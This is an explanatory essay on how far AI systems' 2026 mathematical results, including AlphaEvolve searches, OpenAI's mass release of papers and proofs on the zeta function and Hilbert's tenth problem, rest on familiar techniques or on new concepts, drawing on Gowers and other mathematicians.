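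In another experiment, AlphaEvolve did much better after a hint. It was searching for small Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, but the ones it found were larger than the best known. The team then told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately found smaller sets and eventually matched the best known size to within a minor term. The system could evidently already produce the ideas it needed, but had not developed them far enough without the hint.

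In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems, each with 100 rounds of proposals, and sorted the changes to the programs by type. The most common type was adjusting numbers in an existing program. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to improve its score. The team also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers using a standard optimiser, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run.

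So much of the later progress in these runs needed no new ideas. The runs were short and did not use AlphaEvolve itself, so the rare structural changes may matter more in the searches that set records.

### What specialists recognised in the results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of these problems in full and special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems.

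One of the papers made substantial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis six weeks before Alpöge's proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood zeros, they all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places them exactly on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge, which gets narrower higher up the strip. OpenAI's paper excluded them from everything beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, everything below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip.

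According to the paper, its contribution was to make two existing comparison methods compatible. It also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark, on the paper's originality. But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who rated the result very highly and wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of it that did not also settle the Riemann hypothesis. The main ingredients were known, but specialists had not expected them to yield this result on its own.

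In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer, a mathematician who works on geometry and groups, describes recognising his own technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat at close range, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. He writes that both papers appear in the solutions, which he calls "deeply creative" although they rely on a trick he knew better than almost anyone.

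Other solutions did not use the approach people had taken. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method for deciding whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The same question for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a suitable formula. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's proof does not use such a definition. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

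In an earlier case, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of Erdős's problems about primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no member divides another. People had worked on the problem for 60 years, starting from Erdős's approach through probability theory. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave the model the problem with no other information. According to Physics World, earlier language-model solutions to Erdős problems had used standard techniques, but this one took an entirely different approach from the human one. This is good evidence that a model trained on human text need not follow the approach people took to a problem. It is weaker evidence of a new concept, because an approach can be new to one problem and standard elsewhere.

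### Why known techniques can still give unfamiliar proofs

A system with very broad knowledge can try combinations of techniques that no single person could. Suppose, to use invented figures, that mathematics has 1,000 techniques and a problem needs the right three. There are about 166 million ways to choose three, and a mathematician who knows 50 of the techniques can form only 19,600 of these combinations, or about one in 8,500. A proof can therefore use only techniques that some mathematicians know well, even if no single mathematician knew all the techniques needed to try it.

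By the definition used so far, such a proof is not a familiar strategy, because people working on the problem would have given it a tiny probability. But they may find it easy to understand afterwards. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) makes a related point by dividing AI advances into counterexamples to statements people were trying to prove and new uses of techniques that the experts on a problem "either did not know or did not think of using".

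Gowers noticed that experts tend to be amazed by AI proofs at first, then find on closer inspection that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. People can easily underestimate how much information such a hint contains. If an expert would try the approach once in 1,000 attempts without the hint and half the time with it, the hint makes the approach 500 times as likely. A short phrase such as "try ergodic theory" might do that. Hindsight can also make the step look easier than it was, as with strange moves in Go.

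A proof built from familiar ideas can still be hard to read. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, and Henry Wilton, who works on group theory, told Proofs and Prompts that it would take months to check and digest all the proofs in his area.

### What language models are good at

In August 2026, after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers wrote that language models had two clear strengths. They can draw on a lot of mathematics, and they are fast enough to make many failed attempts before one succeeds. He expected people to keep an advantage, perhaps briefly, on problems that require judging early which approaches are promising.

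This judgement matters because it greatly reduces the number of paths to search. Suppose each step of an argument has ten plausible continuations, only one of which is right. A six-step proof is then one of a million paths, which a computer might search, but a twelve-step proof is one of a trillion. A mathematician who can discard all but two continuations at each of the twelve steps has only 4,096 paths to consider. From using ChatGPT, Gowers had the impression that it did not yet have this "nose" for progress. It often claimed to have reduced a problem to a narrower question, then did the same again without getting closer to a solution.

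Some successes do look like search on a scale people cannot manage. Mathematicians had long looked for a polynomial equation whose solutions have the symmetries of a structure called M23, and by the 1980s they had succeeded for the other 25 structures of its kind. *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* (Chiou) describes how a team of six used AI in 2026 to comb through combinations of symmetries and found an equation for M23 within three months. People chose the problem, and the article credits both their insight and the scale of the search.

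The October results fit this picture less well. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If exploring one approach takes 20,000 tokens, that allows 50 to 1,000 approaches. An approach with a one-in-a-million chance of being tried would almost never come up. So the model probably gave the successful approaches a fair probability from the start, even though people had missed them. Those probabilities may come from training text that combines knowledge from many fields, or reinforcement learning may have changed them. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or sharpens old ones applies here too, since nobody has reported how often the base model would find the same proofs.

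This estimate does not cover the paper on the zeta function, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure. It also leaves out the roughly 3,600 problems the model did not solve. Some of those may need an idea that the model gives too low a probability to try.

### The counterexample theory

When Gowers wrote, most of the famous problems that language models had solved involved finding an example or a counterexample. Gowers doubted that this showed AI to be good at searching for unusual objects but unable to develop a theory, partly because it isn't always clear what counts as finding an example. A theorem of Ivan Vinogradov states that every odd number above some size N is a sum of three primes. Because the theorem claims that such an N exists, Vinogradov could be said to have found an example. Nobody describes it that way, because the hard part was proving that every larger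 odd number is a sum of three primes.

A later count was also evidence against the theory. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, and that most of the results were general proofs.

This count is weak evidence about how familiar the methods are, because a counterexample may come from a surprising new construction and a general proof may be a long series of routine steps. The count is also consistent with Gowers's own explanation, since trying many known techniques quickly should help find both counterexamples and proofs.

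### Do human mathematicians do anything different?

Most human proofs also combine known tools. In an earlier 2026 post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers noted that a clever-looking argument from a language model often turns out to have precedents, but added that the same is true of "quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics". Sauer cites the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

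The difference, if there is one, is more likely to be in new concepts. Concepts are often valuable because they make later work easier. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that one of his best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. A count of solved problems would include the short proof but not the work of finding the right preliminaries.

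Gowers says he would be confident that language models had caught up if one produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 result on cap sets. Most human mathematicians never meet this standard. It also takes time to apply, because it depends on whether other people find uses for the method. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the clever ideas in OpenAI's papers if they came to understand them. If he is right, some of these ideas may turn out to be new concepts. Four other papers in the release already cite the result on the zeta function, but they could be using the result without using the method behind it.

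Human influence is clearer in the choice of questions. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had posed, in some cases decades ago. Nicholas Williams points out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. The results of 2026 are therefore better evidence about how AI systems solve problems than about what they would choose to study.

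In a fair comparison, specialists would trace each main idea in AI and human solutions to earlier work, without being told which solutions came from AI. The problems would be of similar difficulty, and anything that identifies a solution's origin would be removed. The human solutions are needed as a baseline because "not all that novel" could describe almost any good paper.

Comparing AI proofs with each other would help too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI, a few hours apart, released proofs of the 1979 conjecture that two classes of computational problem, VP and VNP, are different. If the two proofs rely on the same idea, the cause could be the problem itself or the human mathematics that both labs' models learned from. Gowers suggests giving carefully designed problems to weaker models that have been partly shielded from the mathematical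 literature, which could help separate these explanations. If those models found the same idea as models trained on the full literature, the idea would probably have come from the problem.
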